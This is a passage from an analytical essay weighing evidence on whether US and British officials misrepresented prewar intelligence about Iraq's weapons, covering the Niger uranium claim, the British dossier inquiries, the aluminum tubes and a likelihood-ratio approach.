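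The minority also complained that the committee had not let the officials respond. An official's explanation could not have changed whether a speech matched the Estimate, but he might have pointed to another report he had relied on, and the committee could have compared the speech with that. Anyone who wanted to say fairly why he had gone further than the agencies would also have needed to interview him. Prados adds that Republicans had no part in drafting the report and that the majority rejected their amendments. He remarks that Democrats had made identical complaints in 2004, when Republicans were using the same rules.

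The complaint that drew the most attention was that the committee had examined only the Bush administration's statements. Bond quoted prewar statements by Democrats, including Rockefeller. Time (2008) reported that Rockefeller had told the Senate on 10 October 2002 of his "inescapable conclusion" that the threat from Saddam's weapons was serious enough to authorize Bush to deal with it. The minority also wanted the committee to review statements by the Clinton administration.

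Rockefeller replied that members of Congress did not speak with a president's authority and had not been the ones pushing for an invasion. He said they also saw less of the intelligence, since they did not get the daily briefings or raw reports, and that they received the Estimate only three days before the Senate expected to vote.

The first part of Rockefeller's reply is a good reason to examine the administration first. His point about access is weaker in his own case, because his committee held a hearing on the Estimate on 2 October, eight days before he spoke. The Democrats' statements do not excuse Bush for departing from the intelligence.

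The minority's remaining objection was that the committee had used only finished intelligence, when officials had seen much more, including raw reports that might have justified some of their claims. But officials also received warnings that never appeared in a finished report, and the best-documented ones concern uranium.

### Uranium from Africa

On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign intelligence service that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Most analysts thought this possible. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, called it "highly suspect", because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines. A second report, in February 2002, included the purported text of a contract for 500 tons a year. That report led to Cheney's questions about the deal and to Joseph Wilson's trip to Niger.

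Wilson returned convinced that the story was untrue, but one thing he had learned seemed to support it. A former prime minister of Niger said that a businessman had asked him in 1999 to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations", which the former prime minister took to mean buying uranium. According to *Niger Conclusions*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report, most analysts found the original reports more believable after reading about Wilson's trip.

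The October 2002 Estimate said that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to get uranium, but that analysts could not confirm it had succeeded. They left the claim out of their key judgments because they did not think it was important enough. While formatting the document, staff accidentally moved INR's dissent on the claim about 60 pages away from the uranium passage.

By then White House aides had tried to put the claim into Bush's speeches. The White House told the Senate committee in 2004 that the CIA had cleared it for his use on 11 and 24 September 2002, and the committee repeated this in its report. Henry Waxman, the Democratic chairman of a House oversight committee, later collected testimony that contradicts this account. Waxman (2008), in *The President's Claim that Iraq Sought Uranium from Niger*, quotes John Gibson, a speechwriter on the National Security Council staff, as saying that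 the CIA had kept the claim out of the UN speech because it was "not sufficiently reliable". Robert Joseph, who handled weapons proliferation for Rice, had passed this objection on to Gibson.

Jami Miscik of the CIA testified that she phoned Rice on 24 September because Rice's staff "wouldn't take it out" of another speech. Rice agreed to remove it. Gibson acknowledged that a junior CIA official may have suggested changes to the wording in the UN speech, which might partly explain the White House's version. Rice never testified to Waxman's committee, so her account is missing.

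The claim reappeared in a draft of the Cincinnati speech, which said Iraq had been "caught attempting to purchase" up to 500 tons of uranium oxide in Africa. In a memo on 5 October, the CIA asked the White House to delete the sentence because the amount was in dispute and it was debatable whether Iraq could get uranium from that source. Leading to War (2003) reproduces a press account in which the White House acknowledged that the memo had gone to Hadley and to Michael Gerson, Bush's chief speechwriter. The next draft kept the claim but replaced the figure with "substantial amounts". Tenet then phoned Hadley and told him the president "should not be a fact witness on this issue". The White House removed the sentence, and the CIA sent a second memo calling the evidence weak.

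The CIA was less consistent elsewhere. On 7 October, the day of the speech, it suggested that another White House paper say Iraq had "sought uranium from Africa to feed the enrichment process", and it suggested the same words again in January. In December, WINPAC, the CIA's weapons analysis center, criticized Iraq for not declaring its efforts to buy uranium from Niger.

The CIA paid little attention to evidence that the whole story was false. On 9 October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents about the supposed sale. An INR analyst noticed a "funky" embassy stamp on them, which also appeared on an accompanying paper about a joint military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the world's major powers. He found the campaign completely implausible. He offered copies of the documents to his colleagues in other agencies. The CIA's copy apparently went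 into a vault, and CIA analysts didn't ask for the documents until January, after he had written that the purchase agreement "probably is a hoax".

Tenet received a draft of the State of the Union address on 27 January 2003, the day before Bush delivered it, and passed it to an assistant. He later testified that he never read it. Joseph had discussed the uranium sentence by telephone with Alan Foley, the head of WINPAC. According to Kaufmann, citing the *New York Times*, Foley told Joseph the claim was not credible. But both men told the Senate committee that they had talked only about protecting secret sources, and that the British dossier was a convenient public source to cite.

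The committee believed them and concluded that nobody at the CIA had asked the White House to remove the sentence or questioned its credibility while reviewing the speech. However, Tenet had said in July 2003, in *Statement From CIA Director George Tenet On Niger*, that the reviewers had raised "several concerns about the fragmentary nature of the intelligence". He added that they had let the sentence through because it described the British report correctly, and that this should not have been the test.

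These accounts conflict, so it is unclear whether Joseph heard a new warning in January. He had already heard one in September, if Gibson is right. By January the CIA had also warned Rice, Hadley and Gerson in some form, though one of them could have forgotten a short call or a memo about a sentence that had been cut from an earlier speech. Waxman offers no evidence that anyone warned Bush.

The aides may still have believed the claim. CIA nuclear analysts and Foley told the committee that in January they thought Iraq was probably seeking uranium in Africa. If the CIA's own specialists believed it, it is hard to show that the White House did not. But Rice's staff had good reason to know that the CIA had refused to let Bush vouch for the claim. Citing the British without mentioning the refusal was concealment, at least by anyone who remembered it. Saying that the British had "learned" of Iraq's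 efforts made it worse, because people can learn only what is true. Bush could have said that the British government believed Iraq had sought uranium, which would have been accurate and less frightening.

On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic. The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The invasion was still more than a week away, but Tenet did not say publicly until July that approving Bush's sentence had been a mistake.

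## The British inquiries: Hutton, Butler and Chilcot

The British government's dossier of 24 September 2002 is much better documented than Bush's uranium sentence, where the dispute depends largely on what a few officials remember saying on the telephone. The records include several drafts of the dossier and many of the e-mails and memos about them. Three inquiries examined this material. Lord Hutton, a judge, reported in January 2004, and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported that July. Sir John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee, published the Iraq Inquiry's report in 2016. The papers show almost day by day how the dossier's wording changed, but people still disagree about why it changed.

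### Drafting the dossier

The Hutton Inquiry's *The issues which arise* recounts that officials began in February 2002 with a paper on four countries' weapons and narrowed it to Iraq in March. They held it back, and on 3 September Blair announced that the government would publish it within weeks. John Scarlett, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), took charge of the text. Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, chaired two meetings about the paper's format and told Scarlett that it would be credible only if it was, and appeared to be, the intelligence officials' own work.

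On 11 September one of Scarlett's staff asked the agencies for any last items for the dossier, explaining that Blair's office wanted it to be "as strong as possible within the bounds of available intelligence". Blair later accepted this as a fair description of his view, provided that the agencies decided what the bounds were.

Campbell influenced the dossier's wording to some extent. On 17 September he sent Scarlett 16 comments, most of which would have made the text stronger or clearer. Scarlett accepted many of them but refused others. Campbell asked whether the dossier could say that Iraq had "secured" uranium from Africa, and Scarlett allowed only "sought". The drafters also toned down a passage on the aluminum tubes and removed a reference to an improvised nuclear device, for which they had no intelligence.

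Prados compared the June draft with the published dossier and saw its claims harden as they had in the CIA's public paper. The dossier did become more alarming, but Scarlett also refused requests from Blair's office, which is hard to explain if he was willing to publish whatever it wanted.

### The 45-minute claim

MI6 received the report behind this claim on 29 August from a source it considered reliable, who was passing on what a senior Iraqi officer had said. The report did not specify which weapons he meant, or where the Iraqis would move them from or to. Scarlett's staff took it to mean battlefield munitions, such as mortar shells, stored near the units that would fire them.

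| September 2002 | Document | What it said about the 45 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th | Draft of a secret assessment | Intelligence "indicates" that munitions from "forward-deployed storage sites" could be ready for firing in that time |
| 9th | Final secret assessment | Intelligence "indicates" that munitions could be ready in 20 to 45 minutes; no mention of storage sites |
| 16th | Draft dossier | Summary: some weapons "could be ready". Main text: Iraq's military "may be able" to deploy them |
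| 19th | Draft dossier | Summary: some weapons "are deployable". Main text: the military "are able" to deploy them |
| 24th | Published dossier | As on the 19th, with the claim also in Blair's foreword |

The drafters had received two opposite complaints on 17 September. Analysts at the Defence Intelligence Staff thought the summary was too strong for a claim from a single source and proposed "intelligence suggests". Campbell pointed out that "may" in the main text was weaker than the summary. Scarlett's staff removed the inconsistency by changing "may be able" to "are able" in the main text, although in one passage they added "intelligence indicates" before the claim.

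Scarlett told the Hutton Inquiry that his staff had decided to rework the wording before Campbell's note arrived, and that MI6's report contained no hint of "may". The second point is a poor reason for dropping the word, because even when a source states something flatly, analysts still have to decide how far to trust him.

Brian Jones, who supervised the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, put his section's reservations in writing on 19 September. They included questions about the times the dossier gave and its failure to distinguish chemical from biological weapons. He later testified that the information was second-hand and that his section had seen no evidence of recent production or testing to support it. His superiors considered his objections but approved the text. Jones's section never asked Scarlett to leave the claim out, and Jones wrote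 that Iraq had probably continued making chemical agents. He objected to the dossier's use of "shows" for things the intelligence only indicated.

His experts had not seen one important new report, which MI6 issued on 11 September to a very restricted list of readers. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the report played a major part in confirming the JIC's belief that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. MI6 later withdrew it.

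The most misleading omission was that the 45-minute claim referred to battlefield weapons. On 25 September several newspapers ran headlines suggesting that Iraq could fire longer-range weapons that quickly, perhaps at British bases in Cyprus. Geoff Hoon, the defense secretary, had asked which weapons the claim meant and knew they were probably shells. The government issued no correction. Hoon told Hutton that newspapers dislike correcting their stories, and Scarlett called the headlines "a fleeting moment". By the definitions used here, their silence was concealment. Calling the claim itself a lie would require evidence that somebody worded it vaguely in order to mislead.

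Two other cuts made Saddam look more threatening. An early draft of Blair's foreword acknowledged that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London, but the published version did not. And on 19 September Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, objected to a statement that Saddam would use chemical or biological weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". Powell wrote that this supported the argument that Iraq would become dangerous only if Britain and America attacked it, and that he remembered the intelligence differently. Scarlett removed the phrase, and testified that he did so because recent reports did not suggest that Saddam would use the weapons only in defence.

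Scarlett may have been right about the intelligence, but Powell's first reason was political. The cut removed a fact that readers needed to judge whether war would make them safer.

### Hutton and Butler on good faith

On 29 May 2003 the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan said on air that the government "probably knew" the 45-minute figure was wrong before publishing it, and that Blair's office had ordered the dossier "sexed up". His source was David Kelly. Hutton judged the first allegation unfounded. MI6 had trusted its source, and the JIC had approved the text. The 45-minute claim was missing from earlier drafts because the intelligence had arrived late, not because the agencies disbelieved it. Hutton added that his finding would stand even if the intelligence proved unreliable.

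Hutton was more equivocal about the claim that the dossier had been "sexed up". He thought the charge was unfounded if the phrase meant adding intelligence that officials knew or believed to be false or unreliable, which is how he believed listeners would have understood it. But he accepted that the government could be said to have sexed up the dossier if the phrase meant making the case as strong as the intelligence allowed. He also could not rule out that Blair's wishes had "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues to use somewhat stronger language than usual. Such an influence would be close to Pillar's account of politicization without orders.

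Hutton thought the reliability of the intelligence was outside his remit. Butler examined it and set extracts from the JIC's secret assessments beside the dossier. The JIC had warned ministers in March 2002 that intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy", and in September that it "remains limited". The dossier instead said that the government could publish only limited detail because it had to protect its sources. A reader would naturally assume that the government was holding back better evidence.

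Butler thought readers of the dossier may have believed there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was, PBS (2004) reported. Blair may have reinforced this impression when he told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Butler thought that publishing the dossier with the JIC's authority had put more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear". He told reporters that leaving out the JIC's warnings was a "serious failing", according to The Independent. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that the way the 45-minute claim appeared had raised suspicions that it was included for its "eye-catching character".

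Even so, Butler's committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion. It thought the dossier went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them. The Acronym Institute noted that the committee treated any blame as collective.

There is some tension between these findings. Scarlett's staff had written the JIC's warnings themselves, so they almost certainly knew about them. They may have thought they were simplifying a technical document for the public, but leaving the warnings out still concealed how thin the evidence was. Butler also passed no judgment on Blair's foreword, which contained the dossier's strongest claim. Index on Censorship pointed out that he only reprinted it and invited readers to "reach their own conclusions".

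### Chilcot and "beyond doubt"

Blair wrote in the foreword that he believed the assessed intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons and was continuing his efforts to develop nuclear weapons. Chilcot's report concluded that the intelligence had established neither claim beyond doubt. It based this on what the JIC had written at the time, not on later findings. The JIC had judged that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents, but even the dossier's main text did not say that Iraq was still producing weapons.

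The papers also show some of what Blair had read. On 24 July his foreign policy adviser, David Manning, wrote to him that Britain had "only a hazy idea" of how Saddam could retaliate against an invasion. Manning had asked Scarlett to find out, among other things, whether Saddam had chemical and biological agents at all. In August Blair read two defense intelligence papers. One called the intelligence on Iraq's nuclear weapons program "limited". The other said that Iraq could begin making mustard gas on a significant scale at any time.

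This is good evidence that Blair had seen reasons for doubt, but the intelligence became more alarming in September, before he published the foreword. The JIC's new assessment and MI6's report of 11 September may have made him honestly more certain. His office also asked for the JIC's views on the foreword through its chairman, Scarlett. That counts in Blair's favor, because showing Scarlett the text would have been risky if Blair knew it misstated the committee's judgment. Chilcot faulted the JIC for not making clear to Blair that the intelligence did not go as far as the foreword did.

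Chilcot wrote that he was not questioning Blair's belief, but he called the wording a "deliberate selection" because it rested the claim on what Blair believed rather than on what the JIC had judged. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* argued that charges that Blair lied "seem false", since Chilcot found no evidence that anyone had improperly put intelligence into the dossier. That finding clears Blair of planting false intelligence, but not of knowingly overstating how conclusive the real intelligence was. Cheney's "no doubt" is open to the same charge. The documents make it likely that Blair had the information to know he was overstating the intelligence, but they can't show whether he noticed.

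Chilcot was blunter in a BBC interview in July 2017. He said that a prime minister taking a country to war had to be straight with the nation, and that he did not believe Blair had been. But he also said that the account Blair gave the inquiry was "emotionally truthful" from Blair's point of view, and described him as an advocate who made the most persuasive case he could without departing from the truth. A spokesman for Blair replied that all these issues had been dealt with. When the report came out a year earlier, Blair had said it should lay to rest allegations of bad faith, lies or deceit.

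Chilcot's remarks seem to accuse Blair of spin. But if Blair knew that "beyond doubt" was too strong, he did depart from the truth, at least about the strength of the evidence.

### The Downing Street memo

The memo of 23 July 2002, which leaked in 2005, records a meeting between Blair and his senior ministers and advisers. Blair's private secretary Matthew Rycroft wrote it. Dearlove, the head of MI6, had just returned from Washington and reported that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force, "justified by the conjunction of terrorism and WMD". The next sentence, now famous, describes intelligence and facts as "being fixed around the policy".

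Many opponents of the war read this as an admission that Washington was rigging the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that he had meant the attempts "to join up terrorism and Iraq", and that he "radically disagreed" with them. Jervis had already read the sentence much as Dearlove explained it.

Dearlove had an interest in playing the phrase down by 2010, but a note written the day before the meeting supports him. After reading Dearlove's report from Washington, Manning told Blair that the British, unlike Rice, considered the links between Iraq, terrorism and WMD "not proven at best". British officials therefore already disagreed with Washington about terrorism, though they largely agreed that Iraq had the weapons.

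Even on this reading, the head of MI6 was saying that the Americans were arranging evidence to suit a war. That would be cherry-picking or politicization, but it would not show that they disbelieved the evidence. Manning thought the administration was "convincing itself" that it had a duty to act.

Blair did not reject the al-Qaeda argument as firmly as his advisers did. On 28 July he wrote to Bush that they needed to make a public case for war. He said it would be "hugely persuasive over here" if they set out all the evidence on weapons and, "as seems possible", added a link to al-Qaeda. Blair was thinking like an advocate, less than a week after Manning had told him the link was unproven.

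Dearlove's report on his trip is also some of the best evidence for Mearsheimer's charge that the administration only pretended to be open to peace. Dearlove wrote that he had been told the decision to act "had already been taken", leaving only how and when to be settled. A senior American official told him that Washington meant to set the threshold for inspections so high that Iraq could not delay American policy. Dearlove recorded this in July 2002, before there was a war to justify or excuse. But he was repeating what other people told him, and they may have thought Bush was more decided than he was.

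### How soon the danger would come

Jervis thought Chilcot's report largely confirmed what scholars already believed. He agreed that both governments had exaggerated the case for war, but concluded that leaders misled the public less about the danger they saw than about how soon they expected it. Their internal papers show that neither government thought Saddam was about to give weapons to terrorists. Both worried that he might do so eventually, and September 11 had made them less willing to take that chance. Jervis supposes they doubted that the public would take a distant danger as seriously as they did.

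Much in the British papers supports this. According to Campbell's diary, Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, told the July meeting that Iraq would rank last of the four countries whose weapons worried Britain. In the dossier's foreword, Blair called the threat "serious and current". The dossier also said Iraq could make a bomb in one to two years if it got fissile material and parts from abroad, but did not discuss how likely that was. Its summary highlighted a research institute's suggestion that Iraq might need only months once it had the material, although the main text made clear that the British government took a very different view.

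Jervis's explanation fits the dossier better than everything Blair said. Blair argued when he presented the dossier to Parliament that the threat would become real at some point in the future, so he did not always hide the longer timescale. He may also have called the threat "current" because he thought Iraq was working on weapons at the time, not because he expected an attack soon. If he used the word to make people expect one, he was deceiving them about the timing of a danger he feared.

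Jervis also warns against judging leaders' behavior by the outcome. If Saddam had had active weapons programs, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too certain or that Blair had overstated their findings, and nobody would have set up an inquiry like Chilcot's. Jervis doubts the "comforting thought" that only bad policies lead governments to behave unacceptably.

This is a good reason to be careful about inferring bad faith from a disastrous war. It is a weaker objection to Chilcot's main finding about the foreword, because on 24 September 2002 anyone comparing "beyond doubt" with the JIC's assessments would have found the same gap.

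The inspections are a better test of whether Blair and Bush believed Iraq had the weapons. If they had secretly doubted it, they would have feared that the inspectors would clear Saddam, and some trace of that fear would probably have survived. Chilcot's team saw most of the original papers on the dossier and many of Blair's private exchanges. Jervis writes that it would have been "major news" if Chilcot had found that British or American leaders cut the inspections short because of this fear, and he knew of no such evidence in the report.

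## Which kinds of evidence the verdicts rest on

The verdicts on Iraq look more opposed than they are, because the people who reached them were often judging different officials or different claims.

| Verdict | Whom it judges | Which claims | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) and WMD Commission: analysts were wrong but not pressured | Analysts | Weapons | Interviews with analysts; intelligence files |
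| Jervis: honest error, with a possible lie about the reasons for war | Analysts and leaders | Weapons; reason for war | Comparisons of agencies, countries and dates; Feith's memoir |
| Pillar and Rovner: politicization | Analysts and leaders | Certainty; al-Qaeda; reason for war | Pillar's own experience; successive drafts and estimates |
| Leffler: sincere fear | Leaders | Weapons; reason for war; timing of the decision | Interviews; memos from 2001 and 2002 |
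| Mearsheimer: lies | Leaders | Certainty; al-Qaeda; September 11; openness to peace | Public statements set against what officials knew |
| Kaufmann and Schuessler: threat inflation and overselling | Leaders | Certainty; al-Qaeda; Saddam's intentions | Public statements; polls; earlier scholarship |
| Senate Intelligence Committee (2008): accurate on most weapons, not on terrorism | Leaders' statements, not their motives | Weapons; al-Qaeda; postwar Iraq | Speeches set against finished intelligence |
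| Hutton and Butler: no deliberate distortion | British officials | Weapons; the 45-minute claim | Drafts, e-mails and testimony |
| Chilcot: "beyond doubt" was unjustified | Blair | Certainty | The Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments |

Some of the disagreements disappear once these are separated. The WMD Commission's finding that analysts believed what they wrote is compatible with the Senate committee's 2008 finding that politicians went beyond what analysts wrote about terrorism. Bush could also have feared Iraqi weapons, as Leffler argues, while pretending to be surer of them than he was, as Mearsheimer argues. A former CIA analyst took a similar view in a January 2004 essay posted by Brookings, writing that the agencies had overestimated Iraq's programs and that the administration had stretched their estimates to justify going to war at once. The table includes no verdict that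 Bush or Cheney knew Iraq had no weapons.

Jervis and Pillar also differ over how much political wishes affected the agencies' judgments before October 2002. Leffler thinks Bush might have accepted disarmament instead of war, while Mearsheimer thinks the offer to accept it was a pretense. It remains unsettled whether the leaders who said there was "no doubt" realized that the claim was too strong.

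Evidence can help with these questions only if it would probably look different depending on who is right. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true by its probability if the rival explanation is true. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds by four, so someone who began at even odds would end at four to one, or 80 percent. The failure to find weapons has a ratio of about 1 for deciding whether Cheney lied, which leaves the odds roughly unchanged, because it was about equally likely whether or not he lied.

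### Public statements and what the speakers knew

An official who contradicts what he has just been told either is lying or has some reason to disbelieve it. But it is often hard to show what he had been told. A report in an agency's files shows what the government knew, but an official such as Cheney may never have read it. The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes is useful because reporters and Senate staff traced who heard about it and when.

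In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminum alloy. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor, and this alloy is strong enough for rotors. A new CIA analyst, identified only as "Joe" in an October 2004 New York Times investigation, concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. On 10 April 2001 the CIA told senior officials that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program".

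The next day the Energy Department, which builds centrifuges, objected that the tubes were too narrow, heavy and long. Within a month its experts had found a better explanation, that the tubes were meant for small artillery rockets. Iraq had for years made such rockets from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick.

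Joe and his colleagues replied that Iraq was demanding more precision than a rocket needs. They also said the tubes matched a centrifuge that Gernot Zippe, a German scientist, had designed in the 1950s. The Energy Department checked with Zippe and learned that the walls of his tubes were at most 1.1 millimeters thick. The Iraqi tubes also had a protective coating that could react badly with uranium gas. Even if Iraq solved these problems, it would need up to 16,000 Zippe machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it had never built more than a dozen prototypes of any centrifuge. In August 2001 the department's experts called the centrifuge theory "credible but unlikely". A White House official later defended the administration by pointing out that the experts had never called the theory impossible.

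The CIA wrote at least 15 reports on the tubes between April 2001 and September 2002. Officials who had read them told the Times that none mentioned the Energy Department's dissent. But CIA officials said their analysts had repeatedly explained the dissent in briefings for White House staff who worked on nuclear proliferation. A senior administration official, who had known about the disagreement since late 2001, confirmed this. At least some of Rice's staff therefore knew about it long before she discussed the tubes in public.

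On 8 September 2002 the Times ran a front-page story about the tubes that cited unnamed officials and did not mention the dispute. Rice and Cheney discussed the tubes on television that morning. On CNN's *Late Edition* (2002), Rice said they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". She admitted that there would always be some uncertainty about how quickly Iraq could get a bomb, then gave the mushroom cloud warning that Bush used a month later.

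Rice's claim is partly defensible because it was close to what the CIA had written in April 2001. But in October 2004 she said of that period, "I knew that there was a dispute," adding that she had not really known its nature, according to The New York Sun's *Rice Says She Knew of Doubts Over Key Iraqi Nuclear Intelligence*. She lied by Mearsheimer's definition if she understood that experts were arguing about what the tubes were for. Otherwise she was careless, because she could have found out by asking her staff.

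Cheney's spokesman said that the vice president learned of the debate at about the time of the October Estimate. If so, he was not hiding it on 8 September, when he said on NBC News' *Meet the Press* (2002) that he knew with "absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb. But that does not explain his certainty, since according to the Times even the CIA's reports used words such as "suggested", "could mean" and "indicates". In the same interview, Cheney said of the evidence, "We have 10 percent, 20 percent, 30 percent. We don't know how much." He argued that the hidden part was probably worse, as it had been before the 1991 war. He sounds sincerely afraid, but his remarks also show that he knew how incomplete the intelligence was when he claimed to be certain.

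Bush had a better excuse when he told the UN four days later that Iraq had tried to buy tubes used to enrich uranium. The White House had sent the CIA an almost identical sentence the day before, and the agency suggested no changes.

A memo shows that Powell was warned about one of his claims. In February 2003 he told the Security Council that Iraq's tubes were made to a tolerance "that far exceeds U.S. requirements for comparable rockets". Two days earlier, his own intelligence experts had cautioned him in the memo about those words, because a comparable American rocket had similar tolerances. Powell did tell the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, and his spokesman said he had gone with the overall judgment of the intelligence community. That explains why he favored the centrifuge theory, but not why he repeated a detail his experts had told him was wrong. If he read the memo,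 this is harder to excuse than his claim about mobile germ factories, which nobody seems to have warned him about.

### Internal documents

A private memo is often better evidence of what an official believed than a speech is, though less so when the memo reports someone else's views, as the Downing Street memo does.

One internal document shows that the White House at least put the doubts about the tubes in front of Bush. *Bush told repeatedly that aluminum tubes were not for building a nuclear weapon*, published in *Mother Jones*, describes a "President's Summary" from about October 2002. It included the view of the State and Energy departments' intelligence offices that the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. When Hadley found the summary in a 2003 document review, Bush's political adviser Karl Rove warned White House aides that it would look bad if the public learned of it.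 Rove's warning doesn't show that Bush had disbelieved the centrifuge theory.

On 16 August 2002 Rumsfeld asked Major General Glen Shaffer, the head of intelligence for the military's Joint Staff, what percentage of Iraq's weapons programs the United States did not know about. Shaffer sent his answer, a short set of slides, to General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on 5 September. Four days later Rumsfeld sent Myers a note asking him to look at "what we don't know about WMD" and adding, "It is big."

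Walcott (2016), in *What Donald Rumsfeld Knew We Didn't Know About Iraq*, quotes the slides. Shaffer's staff estimated that the United States knew between 0 and about 75 percent of what there was to know about each part of the program. They wrote that their assessments relied "heavily on analytic assumptions and judgment rather than hard evidence", and that evidence on nuclear weapons was especially sparse. They could not confirm the identity of any site that produced, tested, filled or stored biological weapons, or any that produced finished chemical agent. They also doubted that Iraq had everything it needed to build longer-range missiles.

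The Joint Staff still did not doubt that the weapons programs existed. It judged that Iraq was making "significant progress" and believed Iraq had a workable nuclear weapon design and seven mobile germ factories, which the staff could not locate. Emptywheel's *What We Don't Know about What Rummy Didn't Know* (2016) adds that the staff thought a centrifuge program was under development but not yet operating. This is good evidence that the Joint Staff sincerely believed in the weapons and that it told Rumsfeld how little hard evidence there was.

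The Defense Intelligence Agency report that Kaufmann cited, from the same month, has the same mixture. The agency admitted that it lacked reliable information, but it also wrote that Iraq "probably" had chemical stockpiles, according to CBS News.

Former officials told Walcott that neither Powell nor the CIA's leaders received the Joint Staff paper. One officer who was copied on it did not know whether Bush had seen it, but said the White House was "the last place they would have sent it". Walcott thinks the debate within the administration would have been very different if more people had read the paper.

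The political scientist Robert Farley disagrees. In *Uncertainty Kills* (2016), he argues that uncertainty was itself one of the hawks' main arguments for war, because after September 11 they saw not knowing what weapons Iraq had as a reason to invade. Al Mauroni, who worked on chemical and biological threats for the Joint Staff in 2002, also thinks the assessment would have changed nobody's mind. In *Known Unknowns* (2016), he writes that Rumsfeld was interested in the danger to American troops and had no motive to hide the assessment from the administration.

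Farley and Mauroni are probably right about the paper's likely effect inside the government. Cheney made much the same argument on television when he said the missing evidence was probably worse. Rumsfeld had asked for the percentages, which he would have had little reason to do if he had known the threat was invented. But none of this justifies hiding the uncertainty from the public. Rumsfeld sometimes acknowledged it. On 8 September he spoke on television of "a category of things we don't know", but in March 2003 he claimed to know where the weapons were.

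Rumsfeld said the paper's contents had been no secret. "It was all shared, it was all supplied," he told the television host Stephen Colbert in 2016, according to Unredacted's *It is big* (2016). He had put the declassified paper on his own website, The Rumsfeld Papers, in February 2011, but that was eight years after the invasion and does not show that he shared it before the war.

### Conduct

Officials' actions can be better evidence of what they believed than their statements, especially if acting on a false belief would have had serious drawbacks. American commanders planned for chemical and biological attack. Mauroni writes that they assumed Iraq could use such weapons, partly because UN inspectors had never accounted for tons of agent, and that the troops had much better protection than in 1991.

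As Jervis noted, such precautions make sense even against an unlikely attack, so they are weak evidence of how sure the planners were. They are even weaker evidence of what Bush and Cheney believed. If the two men had been lying about the weapons, they would still have had to let the military prepare, because canceling the precautions would have given them away.

Lebovic thinks other conduct points the opposite way. In the roundtable by Costigliola and colleagues, he asks why an administration so worried about the weapons showed little concern that Iraqi troops would use them during the invasion. Mauroni's account suggests an answer, because his office had judged that Iraq had only a small quantity of unconventional weapons and that they would not seriously affect the battle plan. The planners could therefore believe the weapons existed without being very afraid of them. That judgment makes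 the public language about a mortal threat look exaggerated, although Cheney and Bush were talking mainly about terrorists and nuclear weapons, not battlefield use.

Lebovic's question about why the administration did so little to secure the suspected weapons sites is harder to answer. An invasion could itself help terrorists get the weapons, because the guards might flee and leave the sites unprotected.

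Jervis blamed poor planning and a small force for the military's failure to guard weapons sites. The Joint Staff paper suggests another explanation, that the military could not find the sites. This is only a partial excuse, because the agencies had a list of suspected sites, including the depot at al-Musayyib that Powell described to the Security Council. The explanation also makes officials' public claims of certainty about Iraq's weapons look worse.

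The neglect of the sites is some evidence that the leaders were not very afraid of terrorists getting the weapons, but probably not strong evidence, because the administration also planned badly for other postwar problems that it had every reason to take seriously. It is even weaker evidence that anyone thought the weapons did not exist, since officials who secretly expected to find nothing might have guarded the sites to keep up appearances.

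### Judgments by outsiders

Jervis used the agreement of foreign intelligence services as evidence against the claim that the White House pressured the CIA. That agreement does not show that the leaders were honest.

The table below uses invented numbers to show why. The first row compares two explanations of the CIA's belief that the weapons existed, and the second compares two explanations of what leaders said about their certainty. Both comparisons start from even odds.

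| Explanations compared | Chance that foreign services agree, if the first is true | Chance that they agree, if the second is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the first after learning that they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The CIA made an honest error, or White House pressure created its belief | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Leaders honestly stated how certain they were, or they exaggerated it | 80% | 75% | About 1.07 | About 52% |

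If pressure had created the CIA's belief, foreign services free of that pressure should usually have disagreed, so their agreement is evidence against that explanation. But whether Cheney exaggerated his certainty on television had almost no effect on what a French analyst wrote. The second ratio is slightly above 1 because foreign agreement might have made Cheney a little more certain, and so a little more likely to be sincere.

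The real ratio for the CIA is probably lower than 4, because the foreign services agreed less closely than Jervis's letter suggested. We also can't multiply the ratio for each additional country, because the services shared much of their information and their judgments were not independent. If five services had reached the same view independently, the odds would have grown by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024.

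Outsiders mostly disagreed with the CIA about the tubes. British experts thought that Iraq would have to do "substantial re-engineering" to use them in centrifuges, and specialists at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent hours explaining to Joe why he was wrong. Australia's intelligence services knew of the American dispute by July 2002 and called the evidence "patchy and inconclusive". Two months later, Cheney told NBC that many reluctant allies "do not have access to the information we have". That claim is harder to accept because several foreign experts had examined the most important nuclear evidence and found it weak.

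Their disagreement does not show that the White House pressured the CIA into its view of the tubes. A stubborn analyst could have made the same mistake without pressure, and the date of Joe's first report suggests that he did.

### Where and when pressure worked

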